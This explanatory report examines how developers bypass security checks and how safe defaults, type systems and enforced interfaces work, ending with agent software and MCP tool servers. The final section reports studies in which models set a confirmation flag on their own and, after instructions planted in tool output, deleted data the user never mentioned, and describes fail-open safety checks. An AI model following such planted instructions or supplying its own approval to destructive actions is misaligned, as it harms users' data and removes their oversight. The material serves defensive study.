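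The easier an override is, the more likely developers are to use it on correct warnings. At XTech, typing a phrase was often easier than removing the secret, so a developer in a hurry had reason to type it even when the tool was right. Requiring a manager's approval, as one developer in the survey suggested, would discourage this but would also delay everyone with a false alarm. The company could instead make removal easier, for example by catching the secret on the developer's own computer before it enters the version history, as Rahman and colleagues recommend.

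### Deprecation notices

A deprecation notice tells developers that a function still works but that they should stop using it. In Java, the author of a library might mark an unsafe query function like this:

```java
/** @deprecated Use query(), which takes the values separately. */
@Deprecated(since = "4", forRemoval = true)
public Rows rawQuery(String sql) { ... }
```

Programs that call `rawQuery` still compile and run. The author names a replacement in the comment and uses `forRemoval` to tell developers about the plan to delete `rawQuery`.

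Most developers leave existing calls to deprecated APIs alone. In *To react, or not to react*, Sawant, Robbes and Bacchelli (2019) examined 297,254 GitHub projects that used any of 50 Java libraries and found that most did not react to deprecation. Java's designers had already noticed that developers weren't taking deprecation notices seriously, and changed how the notices work. Some of the projects may no longer have had an active developer to read a notice. Developers also won't see a notice in a new version of a library until they install it, and Sawant found in his student thesis that projects often lagged far behind.

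Ignoring a deprecation notice can be reasonable if the function is likely to survive. *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* (2020) cites Zhou and Walker's finding that Java library maintainers often don't deprecate functions before removing them, and that some removed functions come back. Developers who have seen this happen have less reason to replace a call that still works.

Google engineers describe a similar pattern inside the company in a book chapter on deprecation. In their experience, a notice slightly reduces new uses of an old system but rarely leads teams to move existing code. Existing uses also lead to new ones, presumably because developers copy the code around them. They give no figures, but their account agrees with the survey of Rust developers, most of whom preferred safe interfaces in new code and seldom rewrote old unsafe code.

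Notices can also reach people who can't act on them. If a developer's program uses library A, which uses library B, she may see warnings about function calls in B that only B's maintainers can replace. Google therefore shows most deprecation warnings only on lines that a developer has just changed. It reserves more intrusive warnings for when it has set a deadline and a team is actively moving users to the new system. Google's engineers have found that, without a deadline, a notice works best when the new system is dramatically better and users have tools to make the switch themselves.

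*A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs* summarizes studies in which most deprecation notices named a replacement, about 67% in Java and JavaScript and 78% in C# and Android. These figures don't show whether naming a replacement makes developers switch. Comparing notices that name a replacement with notices that don't wouldn't settle the question either, because library authors probably name one more often when an easy replacement exists.

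Naming a replacement doesn't always make the change easy, either. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) examines how replacements differ from the old functions, including in their inputs, return type and class. Changing only a function's name is quick, but a different return type may require changes throughout a program. For `rawQuery`, the developer has to separate every value from the query text, which is the work she avoided in the first place.

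The evidence for supplying the fix itself is better. At Google, developers applied about 3,000 automatic corrections a day during code review. In Gorski and colleagues' experiment, the warnings included replacement code, and most of them led to secure code. In both cases, though, developers were still working on the code, so the results are weak evidence of how they would respond to warnings about code they finished years ago.

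### Comments that silence a linter

Developers can usually silence a linter by adding a comment to the code. In Python, for example, the linter Pylint warns about code that catches every kind of error, because it may hide faults that the author didn't expect. This comment turns the warning off:

```python
except Exception:  # pylint: disable=broad-exception-caught
```

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, or about one per thousand lines of code. More than a third concerned coding conventions such as naming, and only 39 concerned security vulnerabilities, so the total is weak evidence of how often developers dismiss security warnings.

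In the ten projects that the researchers followed over time, suppressions generally accumulated. Developers removed many within a year, but others stayed for more than eight. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the latest versions, 952 (50.8%) no longer silenced anything. Sometimes a developer had fixed the problem and forgotten to remove the comment. In other cases, the linter had changed. When Pylint renamed the warning above from `broad-except`, all 99 suppressions that still used the old name stopped working.

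Old suppressions can hide new problems. In one project, a comment at the top of a file initially silenced three warnings, then 56 more as developers added code hundreds of lines below. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which a suppression began to hide additional warnings, and in 36 of them, different people had added the suppression and the later code. Whoever added the later code may never have known there was a warning to consider. A permanent override that covers a whole file is more prone to this problem than one that applies to a single line or upload.

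The share of suppressions that respond to false alarms depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined a sample of suppressions from Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs, and classed only 4% to 5% as false positives. It assigned another 34% of the suppressions in source code, and 40% of those in settings files, to a separate category for warnings based on assumptions that didn't hold in the program. A developer would probably call many of these false alarms too. Google's definition counts a report as unhelpful whenever the developer does nothing about it, so nearly all of the suppressed warnings would qualify.

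Liargkovas and colleagues judged that 34% of the suppressions in source code, and 27% of those in settings files, hid real problems that developers had put off fixing. Most of the problems in source code looked easy to fix. In the Python projects, Hu and colleagues collected explanations for 206 suppressed warnings, mainly by reading the code's history and partly by asking developers. They attributed 63 to false alarms, 73 to a project's own coding conventions and 26 to fixes that developers thought would take too much work for too little benefit. As at XTech, a more accurate tool would remove many of the overrides but not all.

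Exclusions also build up in the rules that security teams use to detect attacks, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). For example, a team may add one more harmless program to a rule's ignore list. The rule keeps the same structure, so a reviewer who looks only for structural changes won't notice that it now catches less.

Some toolmakers have begun to make suppressions easier to review. Pylint can report suppressions that silence nothing, though this option is off by default. In *RFR*, a message to a mailing list for Java's developers, Joelsson (2025) quotes a proposal to add a similar warning to the Java compiler. Microsoft (2025) announced changes to its C++ analysis tool that help teams track suppressions and record the reasons for them. Later developers can check a written reason, but it takes extra effort to write and can be as perfunctory as the suppression itself.

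AI tools can now add suppressions too. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that first decides whether a warning is a false alarm, then either fixes the code or silences the warning. The option to silence warnings is sound because following a mistaken one can break a program. In one example, a linter recommended deleting a variable that looked unused but was needed by the program. However, if the agent mistakes a real warning for a false alarm, it leaves the fault in place and hides it from the next developer.

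## Changed defaults, removed functions and type systems

According to *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), hundreds of Google's applications have gone more than a decade without a reported SQL injection vulnerability. Google changed its database interfaces so that code that joins a visitor's text into a query doesn't compile. Unlike a warning or a deprecation notice, this works even when developers aren't paying attention to security. Such a change is much harder to make outside a single company, because whoever changes the interface can't repair the programs this breaks.

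### Google's method

Kern calls an operation risky if it is safe only when the programmer has ensured that some condition holds. In C, reading item `i` of an array is risky because `i` must be within the array's bounds. Running a SQL query is risky because the programmer must ensure that an attacker didn't write any part of the command. Google deals with such operations in five steps.

1. Security engineers find the risky operation, such as the function that runs a query.
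2. They forbid ordinary application code to call it. The compiler, or a check that runs before a change joins the shared code, reports any such call as an error and directs the developer to a safe alternative.
3. They wrap the operation in a module whose public functions are safe however a developer calls them.
4. If the module can't check the condition for itself, they create a type that only safely constructed values can have, and the module accepts nothing else.
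5. They keep a central list of modules that may use the risky operation. A developer who needs an exception has to get her module onto the list, and an expert reads the code first.

A wrapper without a type can just move the problem. Kern's example is a function, `getWidgetsBy`, that takes a search condition, joins it to a query and runs it. Only one line now calls the database, but dozens of places call `getWidgetsBy`, and text that an attacker supplies through any of them still reaches the query.

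For arrays, the wrapper can check the condition itself by comparing `i` with the array's length, as Java, Go and Rust do. It can't do the same for a query, because a plain string contains no record of who wrote its characters. The type adds that record.

### A query interface that accepts only fixed text

Google's rule is that a query may contain only text that developers wrote into the program. This is stricter than it needs to be, since some outside text is harmless, but a compiler can check it. The login query looks roughly like this in Go:

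```go
q := safesql.New("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password_hash = ?")
rows, err := db.Query(q, name, pwHash)      // compiles

q := safesql.New("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

// compile error
```

`New` returns a `TrustedSqlString`, the only type that `Query` accepts. The input to `New` has a private type that code outside the module can't name. Go automatically converts text written directly in the program to this type, but it won't convert an ordinary string variable. Joining `name` to the text produces an ordinary string, so the program doesn't compile. The developer who used a placeholder for the password but joined in the name would get the same compile error before anyone could attack the query.

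She can still let visitors sort a list by any column. The module has functions for joining trusted pieces, so the program can choose between `name` and `created_at DESC` at runtime, as long as a developer wrote both. The compiler can verify from the types that this query is safe.

A determined programmer can get around the rule by writing a table of single characters, looking up each character of the visitor's text in it, and assembling a "trusted" query from the results. Java code can also use a feature called reflection to change another module's private data. Kern writes that the character trick has not been a significant problem at Google because it is so obviously inappropriate. The method is meant to protect well-meaning developers from mistakes, and Kern does not recommend relying on it against malicious ones.

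Google began this work in 2013 for Spanner and F1, the two large databases behind most of its user-facing products. SQL injection remains one of the most common vulnerabilities elsewhere, so hundreds of applications would be very unlikely to go a decade without a report of one if the interface had made no difference. The count of zero could still mean that nobody found the faults, and Google gives no count from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

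### Web pages that mix text and code

Cross-site scripting is harder to prevent with types because web pages have many more places where text can turn into code. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It’s Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe a search page that reads the visitor's search term from the page's address and displays it:

```js
keyword.innerHTML = searchTerm;
```

The browser interprets anything assigned to `innerHTML` as part of the page. An attacker can therefore post a link to the real site with code in place of the search term. When a victim follows the link, the code runs with the site's privileges and can send the victim's private data to the attacker. This is called DOM-based cross-site scripting because the flaw is in code that runs in the browser and changes the page through the document object model (DOM).

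Google's engineers read the web's technical standards to list the operations that can run text as code, then sorted them into five groups. One type can't cover them all, because text that is safe to display on a page may be unsafe as a script's address. The engineers made six types, including `SafeHtml` for page content, `SafeUrl` for links and `TrustedResourceUrl` for script addresses.

Developers can make a safe value in four ways, because a rule that allowed only fixed text would not work for a site that displays formatted messages from its users. They can write the text into the program, pass outside text through a sanitizer (a function that removes anything dangerous), or use a page template that treats inserted values as data. If none of these works, they can convert any text, but only after a security expert has reviewed the code.

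The search page has two easy fixes:

```js
keyword.textContent = searchTerm;                        // shows plain text
setInnerHtml(keyword, SafeHtml.sanitize(searchTerm));    // keeps harmless formatting
```

When the compiler rejects the original line, it suggests a replacement if it can, and warns if the replacement might change what the program does, for instance because the sanitizer could remove part of the text. The error message also lists where in the company the developer can ask questions. The checker uses types to avoid some false alarms. It allows an ordinary string as the address of an image, because modern browsers won't run it as code, but not as the address of a script.

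Text written by a developer is not always safe. For example, the compiler would accept the address of a script on an untrustworthy site. Wang and colleagues leave this to code reviewers, who can at least see the address in the program.

### Old code, exceptions and results

Google could not stop product work while developers rewrote old code, so when it made the checks mandatory in early 2018, it automatically exempted existing files that broke the rules. Those files still compiled, but new files had to comply. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files were exempt from one or more checks, even though Google had added more checks.

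Wang and colleagues give vulnerability counts for one product, whose few tens of front-end developers spent about a year cleaning up its code. Outsiders reported ten DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities in the year before the clean-up, two during it and one in the year after. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split as uneven as ten and one would happen only about 1% of the time. However, this was one of the first teams to follow the new rules strictly, and such teams may also have improved in other ways.

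The company-wide figures help rule out some other explanations. DOM-based cross-site scripting made up a falling share of serious vulnerability reports. Over the same period, a growing share of the remaining cases came from old code that did not use the safe interfaces, even though the amount of such code was shrinking. Better training or testing would probably have helped old and new code alike. Old code's longer exposure to attackers might have increased its share, but that wouldn't explain why new code produced so few cases.

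According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities a year. In 2024, Google reported that hundreds of applications built on its hardened web frameworks had together averaged less than one report a year over the previous three years. In its core products, some of which received the protections long after launch, such vulnerabilities had fallen by 90% over a decade. The types don't account for all of the improvement, because the same frameworks also switch on defences in the visitor's browser.

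Between October 2018 and February 2019, security reviewers received an average of fewer than eight requests for exceptions a week, while developers submitted around 10,000 changes involving JavaScript. Reviewers rejected some of the requests because a safe function could already do the job. Developers at Google had to persuade a reviewer that they needed an exception, whereas developers at XTech could override the secret scanner by typing a phrase, and did so for about half of its warnings. The two checks looked for different faults, so the approval process can't explain the whole gap.

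A low number of requests doesn't prove that the safe interfaces suited everyone, because some developers may have dropped a feature or found a way around the checker. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, lets a developer declare that a value has a different type, which can hide a forbidden operation from the compiler. Wang and colleagues consider such deliberate bypasses negligible because reviewers would notice the odd code, but they don't give a count.

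Google made the safe interface easy to find, turned the unsafe one into an error, offered fixes and put experts in charge of exceptions. Because it made these changes together, its results support both the interface explanation and the case for mandates but don't show how much each contributed. Kern argues that the mandate is sustainable only because the safe interfaces cover almost everything developers need. A small team of experts could not have reviewed the code properly if hundreds of people a week had needed exceptions.

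### Android's move to Rust

Around 2019, Android's developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Memory-safety faults made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

Google says that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell as well as their share, which could have fallen just because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. Most of Android's existing code was still in C and C++ in 2024. Developers got this result mainly by changing the language of new code, which suggests that a company can benefit without rewriting everything. Rust wasn't the only cause, since the figures also cover code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, and Android has added other defences against memory faults.

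Vander Stoep also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size made by Google's own Android developers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. Among medium and large changes, developers rolled back (withdrew) Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes.

If the language causes these differences, developers largely lose their economic reason to bypass the safe option, because Rust saves them time even if they would bear none of the loss from a breach. But nobody assigned the languages at random, and many of the C++ changes may have involved old, complicated code, while Rust developers could more often start afresh. Differences in skill are a less likely explanation, since many developers worked in both languages. The review figures also leave out the time people spent learning Rust. Review times improved most between 2023 and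 2024, and Vander Stoep suggests this was because the team had become more expert.

#### The thousand-fold figure

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety vulnerabilities per line as its C and C++ code. Android's developers have found one such vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in the historical data for C and C++. The ratio is about 5,000, which Vander Stoep reports cautiously as "more than 1000x".

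The single vulnerability was in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. A fault in its unsafe code let the program write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, had placed an inaccessible region after the block, so the program crashed before an attacker could have used the fault. Android's developers fixed it before any public release.

One case is very little data, but the gap is too large for chance to matter much. If faults turn up at random, finding one is consistent with an expected count of up to about 5.6 in the same code. Even that would be 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. The bigger uncertainty is whether the two counts are comparable. Researchers and attackers have had many years to find faults in the C and C++ code, while much of the Rust code is new. More faults may emerge as the Rust code ages, although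 it would take thousands to close the gap.

#### What the `unsafe` keyword adds

About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C code, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Android's developers have found one. Vander Stoep suggests three reasons for the difference: Rust keeps most of its checks on inside an unsafe block, developers confine unsafe code to small modules, and reviewers look at it more closely.

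A simplified list shows how a module can contain unsafe code and still be safe to use:

```rust
pub fn get(&self, i: usize) -> &T {
    assert!(i < self.len);            // stops if i is too large
    unsafe { &*self.start.add(i) }    // reads memory without a check
}
```

Other code can call `get` with any number. If the number is too large, the program stops with an error before it reaches the unsafe line. This check works only if `len` is the list's real length, so a reviewer who read these two lines alone could miss another function that sets `len` wrongly. Kern therefore recommends reviewing the whole module. Since `len` and `start` are private, the reviewer doesn't have to read the rest of the program.

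Rust lets any developer use `unsafe` without approval, and most who use it say they knew of no safe alternative. A project can forbid it throughout a library with a setting, or require an expert's approval, as Google does for database queries. An operating system needs some unsafe code, so Android's developers can't ban it completely and are adding a course on it to their Rust training.

### Public changes to a default

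A company that changes its own interface can search for every program that uses it. The developers of a browser or a programming language can't, so they usually leave people a way to restore the old behaviour. It is often unclear how many people do so.

The best evidence comes from browser cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a browser stores for a site and sends back with later requests, often to show that the visitor is logged in. Cross-site request forgery works because the browser attaches this cookie even to requests that a hostile page triggers. Developers could prevent this by adding a `SameSite` setting to the cookie, if they knew about it. Chrome then began treating cookies without the setting as `SameSite=Lax`, which withholds them from most requests that other sites trigger. A developer whose site needs the old behaviour has to write `SameSite=None`.

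*Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) tracked how sites used the setting. Developers adopted it much more slowly once the new default was fully in place, and by the end only 18.94% of sites gave it any value. Restoring the old behaviour requires an explicit value, so at most about 19% of the sites had restored it. The rest relied on the default, whether or not their developers knew it existed. The default protects visitors whose browsers apply it, but visitors using other browsers get no protection on sites that leave the setting out.

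Protection that sites have to switch on has done worse. A site can use a Content Security Policy (CSP) to specify which scripts the browser may run. Developers can first try the policy in report-only mode, which records violations without blocking anything. Like a linter's warnings, these reports protect users only if a developer acts on them. *Fetch Me If You Can* cites a study of 10,000 highly ranked sites between 2012 and 2018, in which 56% of the sites with a policy never moved beyond report-only mode.

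Android's default ban on unencrypted HTTP is weaker evidence for safe defaults than the cookie change, since up to 46% of the apps it applied to switched it off. An app that depends on an old server without encryption stops working under the ban, so its developer has a strong reason to disable it, whereas most sites can probably do without the cookies that `Lax` withholds.

For three other well-known changes, the record shows what the maintainers did but not how developers responded.

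| Change | How to get the old behaviour back | Evidence of what developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome withholds cookies from most requests that other sites trigger | Write `SameSite=None` | At most 19% of sites restored the old behaviour |
| Android 9 blocks unencrypted HTTP | Change a setting in the app | Up to 46% of apps allowed HTTP |
| Python checks certificates for https connections (2014) | Replace one function for the whole program | Only the change is documented |
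| PHP 7 removes its old MySQL functions (2015) | None, short of staying on an older version | Only the change is documented |
| PyTorch 2.6 restricts what a model file can load (2025) | Pass `weights_only=False` | Only the change is documented |

Until late 2014, Python's standard web functions accepted any certificate. The new versions checked it, which broke programs that connected to servers with invalid ones. A developer could fix the certificate, or add this line:

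```python
ssl._create_default_https_context = ssl._create_unverified_context
```

It turns off the check for every connection the program makes through those functions. A developer who had trouble with one test server might paste it in and expose connections to every other server. She could instead make an exception for a single connection, which does much less damage but takes slightly more work because she has to change each call that needs it.

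Loading a model file in PyTorch, a library for building AI models, used to be able to run any code the file's author had put in it. Since version 2.6, the `load` function accepts only a limited range of data unless the developer turns that restriction off. When a file doesn't load, developers see an error message with the warning that `weights_only=False` will probably work but could run malicious code, so they should use it only for files from a source they trust. They can also get the file to load by approving the particular type of data that caused the error. Turning off the restriction is easier, and a developer in a hurry may do that without ever investigating the file.

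PHP's change shows that removing an unsafe function doesn't necessarily remove the fault. The old `mysql_query` function had no support for parameterized queries. Its replacements do, but one of them still accepts a joined string:

```php
mysql_query("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '$name'");         // removed
mysqli_query($db, "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '$name'");   // still works
```

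A developer who only wants her site to run on PHP 7 can change `mysql_query` to `mysqli_query`, pass in the database connection and keep the vulnerability. Because the old function was removed, she has to edit the call, which gives her a chance to notice the problem, but she doesn't have to parameterize the query. Google's interface would have rejected both the original call and the edited one.

### From one company to the open web

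Wang and colleagues list four conditions that made their method easier to adopt at Google. The company reviews all code before accepting it. It keeps most code in one repository that the security team can search and edit. Designated owners must approve any change to certain files, so developers can't quietly add themselves to the list of exceptions. Everyone compiles code with the same tools, so nobody can avoid a check by using a different compiler. A small project can still adopt the method, and Kern suggests that a text search for forbidden functions may be enough to enforce it there. A browser maker, however, has no such control over websites.

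Google has tried to bring the same idea to the web with a browser feature called Trusted Types. When a site switches it on, the browser rejects ordinary strings for `innerHTML` and about 60 similar operations. The site must first pass the text through a policy, which is a function its developers write. A security reviewer can then concentrate on the policies instead of reading the whole site. Because the browser checks values while the page runs, it also catches cases that a compiler misses.

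The feature worked well where skilled teams adopted it. Kotowicz (2021), in *Trusted Types*, reports that Google had moved 130 services to it and had seen no DOM-based cross-site scripting in them. Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, has almost a million lines of code, but a scan found only 108 places that needed attention. Developers could fix 75% of those without writing a policy. Facebook was still rolling the feature out, and early tests of its main application had revealed a long tail of violations. These developers were among the best-resourced in the world and had help from the feature's designers.

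Few other sites have followed. In June 2026, Report URI's *ten years of web security* (2026) found security policies on 170,057 of the sites it crawled, and 318 of those sites (0.2%) required Trusted Types. The share of all sites must be lower, since many have no policy. The crawl may have missed some complex applications that use the feature only after a visitor logs in. For years, only Chrome and related browsers supported Trusted Types. URIports' *Beyond script-src* dates support in Safari to September 2025 and in Firefox to February 2026, so some developers may only recently have thought the feature worth the effort.

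Almost 47% of the same policies included `unsafe-inline`, which lets scripts written directly into a page run and so allows much of what the policy is meant to block. Some of these sites were probably safer than this suggests, because modern browsers ignore the setting when a policy also marks approved scripts with a one-time code. Even so, the word "unsafe" in a setting's name doesn't stop people from using it.

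#### The work left to each site

Switching on Trusted Types takes one line, but writing a good policy can be difficult. In *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues asked 13 web developers to add the feature to a small application. The researchers supplied the activation line, because their earlier tests had shown that developers could simply copy it, and had the participants write the policies.

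An existing sanitizer can remove all code from text, but many sites rely on outside services, such as maps and advertisements, that insert code. The developer of such a site has to write a function that lets this code through and blocks an attacker's. Roth and colleagues cite earlier research that found 88 sanitizers that attackers could get past, in use on 102 web domains. A site can therefore satisfy the browser's check and still be vulnerable. The study had only 13 participants and one small application, so it is better for finding obstacles than for estimating how many developers would fail.

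There is also a much easier way to satisfy the browser:

```js
trustedTypes.createPolicy('default', { createHTML: text => text });
```

The browser applies a policy named `default` to any ordinary string that reaches a restricted operation. This one returns page content unchanged, so the site works as before but is no safer from malicious content than it was without Trusted Types. The browser checks that the text has gone through a policy, but not whether the policy does anything useful. At Google, an expert would have to approve such a conversion, but on an independent site the developer who wants the errors to stop is often the only person who sees it.

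A web framework can do some of this work for the thousands of sites that may use it. Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz, in *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting*, describe how four security engineers and an intern adapted Angular, a popular framework. They worked part-time for about six months, spending about six weeks designing and writing the changes and the rest learning how Angular worked and consulting its maintainers. The changes came to about 2,600 lines, and the team also found and fixed a new vulnerability.

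Angular already let developers bypass its sanitizer, and removing this option would have broken existing sites, so the team kept it but gave it a separate policy named `angular#unsafe-bypass`. A site that restricts which policies the browser may use has to list this one by name before the bypass will work. A reviewer can then see from one line of the site's settings that its developers have allowed the bypass.

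Developers of sites built on Angular still have to switch Trusted Types on. Browser makers could turn it on by default, as Chrome did with `SameSite` restrictions on cookies, but far more sites would break. Trusted Types also blocks ordinary strings passed to `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and Kotowicz cites a study of web applications in which 70% used `eval` in their own scripts and 78% used it in third-party scripts. The owner of a site that lost a cookie could restore it by adding `SameSite=None`, but the owner of a site that depends on `eval` would have to write a policy, rewrite the code or persuade an outside supplier to change theirs.

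## What agent software and tool servers enforce

Most open-source agent software will run a data-deleting tool without asking anyone first, unless a developer has added or turned on an approval step. Of 41 popular applications and SDKs (software kits for building agents), 32 have no approval step by default. Most destructive tools don't ask for confirmation either. Programs usually check a model's replies, but often only their form. These findings come from studies published in 2026 that examined source code, so they cover what programs do by default but not how often anyone is harmed.

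### Three levels of assurance

An agent program leaves some of its decisions to a model, such as which tool to call next or whether to allow a request. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. Of the models' outputs, 48% could determine what the program did next or run as code, and 73% of those took effect without a person seeing them first.

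A programmer who calls an ordinary function can rely on its code to behave the same way each time. A model's reply can vary between runs, and text that the model reads can steer it. If something must always be true of the reply, the surrounding program has to make sure of it. Weng and colleagues sort the rules that programs impose into three assurance levels, according to how firmly each rule holds. Suppose an agent must never delete a customer database:

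| Assurance level | How the program imposes the rule | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The prompt tells the model not to delete databases | The model makes a mistake or follows an instruction hidden in a document |
| Code-checked | The program inspects each command and rejects deletions | A fault in the check |
| Capability-bound | The agent has no means of deleting a database | Nothing the model writes |

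A tool that accepts only a user's name and places it in a parameterized query is at the third level, because the model cannot change the command.

The programs enforced 78% of their existing rules at the second or third level. Enforcement was much weaker for rules in the prompt, 67% of which were only requests to the model. Some of these would have been easy to check. For example, the prompt in TradingAgents, a stock-trading program, requests at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Code could have enforced 268 rules about the form of a reply that existed only in prompts.

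STORM, a program that researches a topic and writes an article about it, has a check that exists in code and still fails. It first asks a model whether the topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to answer "Yes." or to answer "No" with a reason. The program then handles the reply roughly like this:

```python
reply = ask_model(topic_prompt)
if reply.startswith("No"):
    return explain_rejection(reply)
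return "Approved"
```

Any reply that doesn't begin with a capital N and a small o counts as approval. If the model answers "no" in lower case, the program approves the topic. It also approves the topic if the model answers "I can't help with that". A stricter version would look for the one answer that permits the work:

```python
if reply.strip() == "Yes.":
    return "Approved"
return "Rejected"
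```

The first version fails open, proceeding when it can't tell what the safety check found, while the second fails closed and stops. The second will sometimes reject a harmless topic because the model wrote "Yes, that's fine", but the program could prompt the model again. Neither version can catch a mistaken "Yes.", because both rely on the model's judgement.

### Rules written without sight of the code

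To find missing checks, researchers need a separate list of what the program should enforce, because a missing check leaves no trace in the code. Weng and colleagues produced such a list with four AI agents, each given different information.

1. The first agent read the code and described what the call site was for, leaving out how the program did it. Each statement had to remain true even if developers replaced the prompt and all the checks.
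2. The second agent saw only this description. It worked out how the job could go wrong and wrote rules to prevent that. For each rule, it had to give an example of a failure that would otherwise occur, and the rule could not forbid legitimate behaviour.
3. The third agent saw only the code and listed the rules that the program actually imposed.
4. The fourth agent compared the two lists.

For STORM, the first agent might write that the call site determines whether a topic is acceptable before research begins. From that description alone, the second agent could conclude that the program must not proceed without clear approval. An agent that had read the code first might have accepted the search for "No" as adequate.

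Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work, and those who reviewed the expected rules did not see the code either. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might still have written somewhat different rules.

The programs did not fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected rules. Usually, a program checked the right thing but only for some values or in some circumstances. Programs had no corresponding check for 15% of the rules. Where a rule called for removing an ability, programs did so only 25% of the time and more often relied on a check in code.

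Although 82% of call sites had checks in code both before and after the call, only 5.3% met every expected rule. The 5.3% mostly follows from the 63% of rules that were not met. A call site typically has four rules, and if it met each one independently 37% of the time, it would meet all four only about 2% of the time. The gap between 82% and 5.3% is more useful, because it shows that counting checks is a poor way to judge whether a program is safe.

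Weng and colleagues traced each of the 1,697 cases of an unmet rule through the code and ruled out 1,407 as security problems, either because another check caught the bad value later or because the worst result was a crash or a poor answer. They judged the other 290 exploitable, but enforcing the missing rule would have blocked or narrowed the attack in only 114 of them. Those 114 came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers reproduced 38 of them.

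Several of the faults did not require an attacker. JARVIS, a program that chooses among AI models, picked one outside the list of candidates in all five test runs. The model making the choice had invented identifiers that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and the program didn't check them against the list. In Skyvern, which operates a web browser, a policy check correctly denied a click, but the code that performed the click never read the result of the check.

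For each of the 38 faults, the researchers wrote a patch of between 1 and 366 lines that enforced the missing rule. Every patch stopped the original failure, and 23 removed the fault completely. The other 15 left some risk, for instance because no simple test could separate good replies from bad ones. The researchers already knew where each fault was, so the patches show that code can enforce these rules, but not that a developer would have noticed the need for a patch.

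A safeguard that treats its own errors as approvals can also defeat the safeguards after it. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional check that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the check returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the call if they received an error, but they never do because the check returns an approval instead.

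### A question that never reaches the user

The same choice between failing open and failing closed arises when a person is supposed to decide. In MCP, the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, a server can send a question to the host, which shows it to the user and returns the answer. This feature, called elicitation, works only if the host supports it.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, describe a server in MCP's official registry with a tool for deleting an entire database. Its confirmation step works roughly like this:

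```python
def drop_database(name):
    if host_supports_questions():
        if not ask_user(f"Delete the database {name}?"):
            return "Cancelled"
    delete_database(name)
```

Suppose a developer connects this server to Cline, a coding assistant, and the model misreads a request to clean up some test data.

1. The model calls `drop_database` with the name of the wrong database.
2. Cline doesn't prompt before MCP tool calls by default, so it passes the call to the server.
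3. The server checks whether Cline can display questions. By default, it can't.
4. The server skips the question and deletes the database.

The server's author wrote a confirmation step, but the user never sees it. The same would happen by default with the chat application LibreChat and with two SDKs, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel.

The MCP specification doesn't specify whether a server should proceed or refuse when it can't prompt the user for confirmation. Proceeding has a practical justification, because the server can't detect whether the host has already prompted the user, and always refusing would sometimes block an action the user had just approved. Some server authors rely on the host to prompt. According to its instructions, a server that controls the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls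 themselves", but clients often don't.

### What tool servers do before a destructive action

To estimate how common such cases are, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two AI models classified the tools, and a third settled their disagreements.

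| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive, but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but proceeds if the host can't display the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has approved | 0.5% |

The first two rows account for the 90% of destructive tools that have no confirmation on the server. The plausible range for that figure is 82% to 95%, but the split between the two rows is much less certain. The researchers' automated search missed most destructive tools, so they corrected the estimates using 40 repositories that they examined in full. The AI models also classified some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. Human reviewers disagreed with the classification of 5 of 56 tools for this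 reason.

A confirmation that the model can supply usually takes the form of an extra input:

```python
def delete_note(title, confirm=False):
    if not confirm:
        return "To delete this note, call again with confirm=true"
    remove(title)
```

This message goes to the model, although it looks like a permission prompt for the user. Yao and colleagues built a test server with a tool like this and asked an agent to delete a particular note. In 135 of 160 runs, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm=true` on its first call, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user. This did no harm because the user wanted that note deleted, but the flag added no protection. When the researchers planted instructions in a tool's output, several other models also set the flag to delete something the user had never mentioned.

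Typing a phrase to override XTech's secret scanner at least gave a developer a moment to reconsider and made her responsible for the decision. Filling in one more input has no comparable effect on a model.

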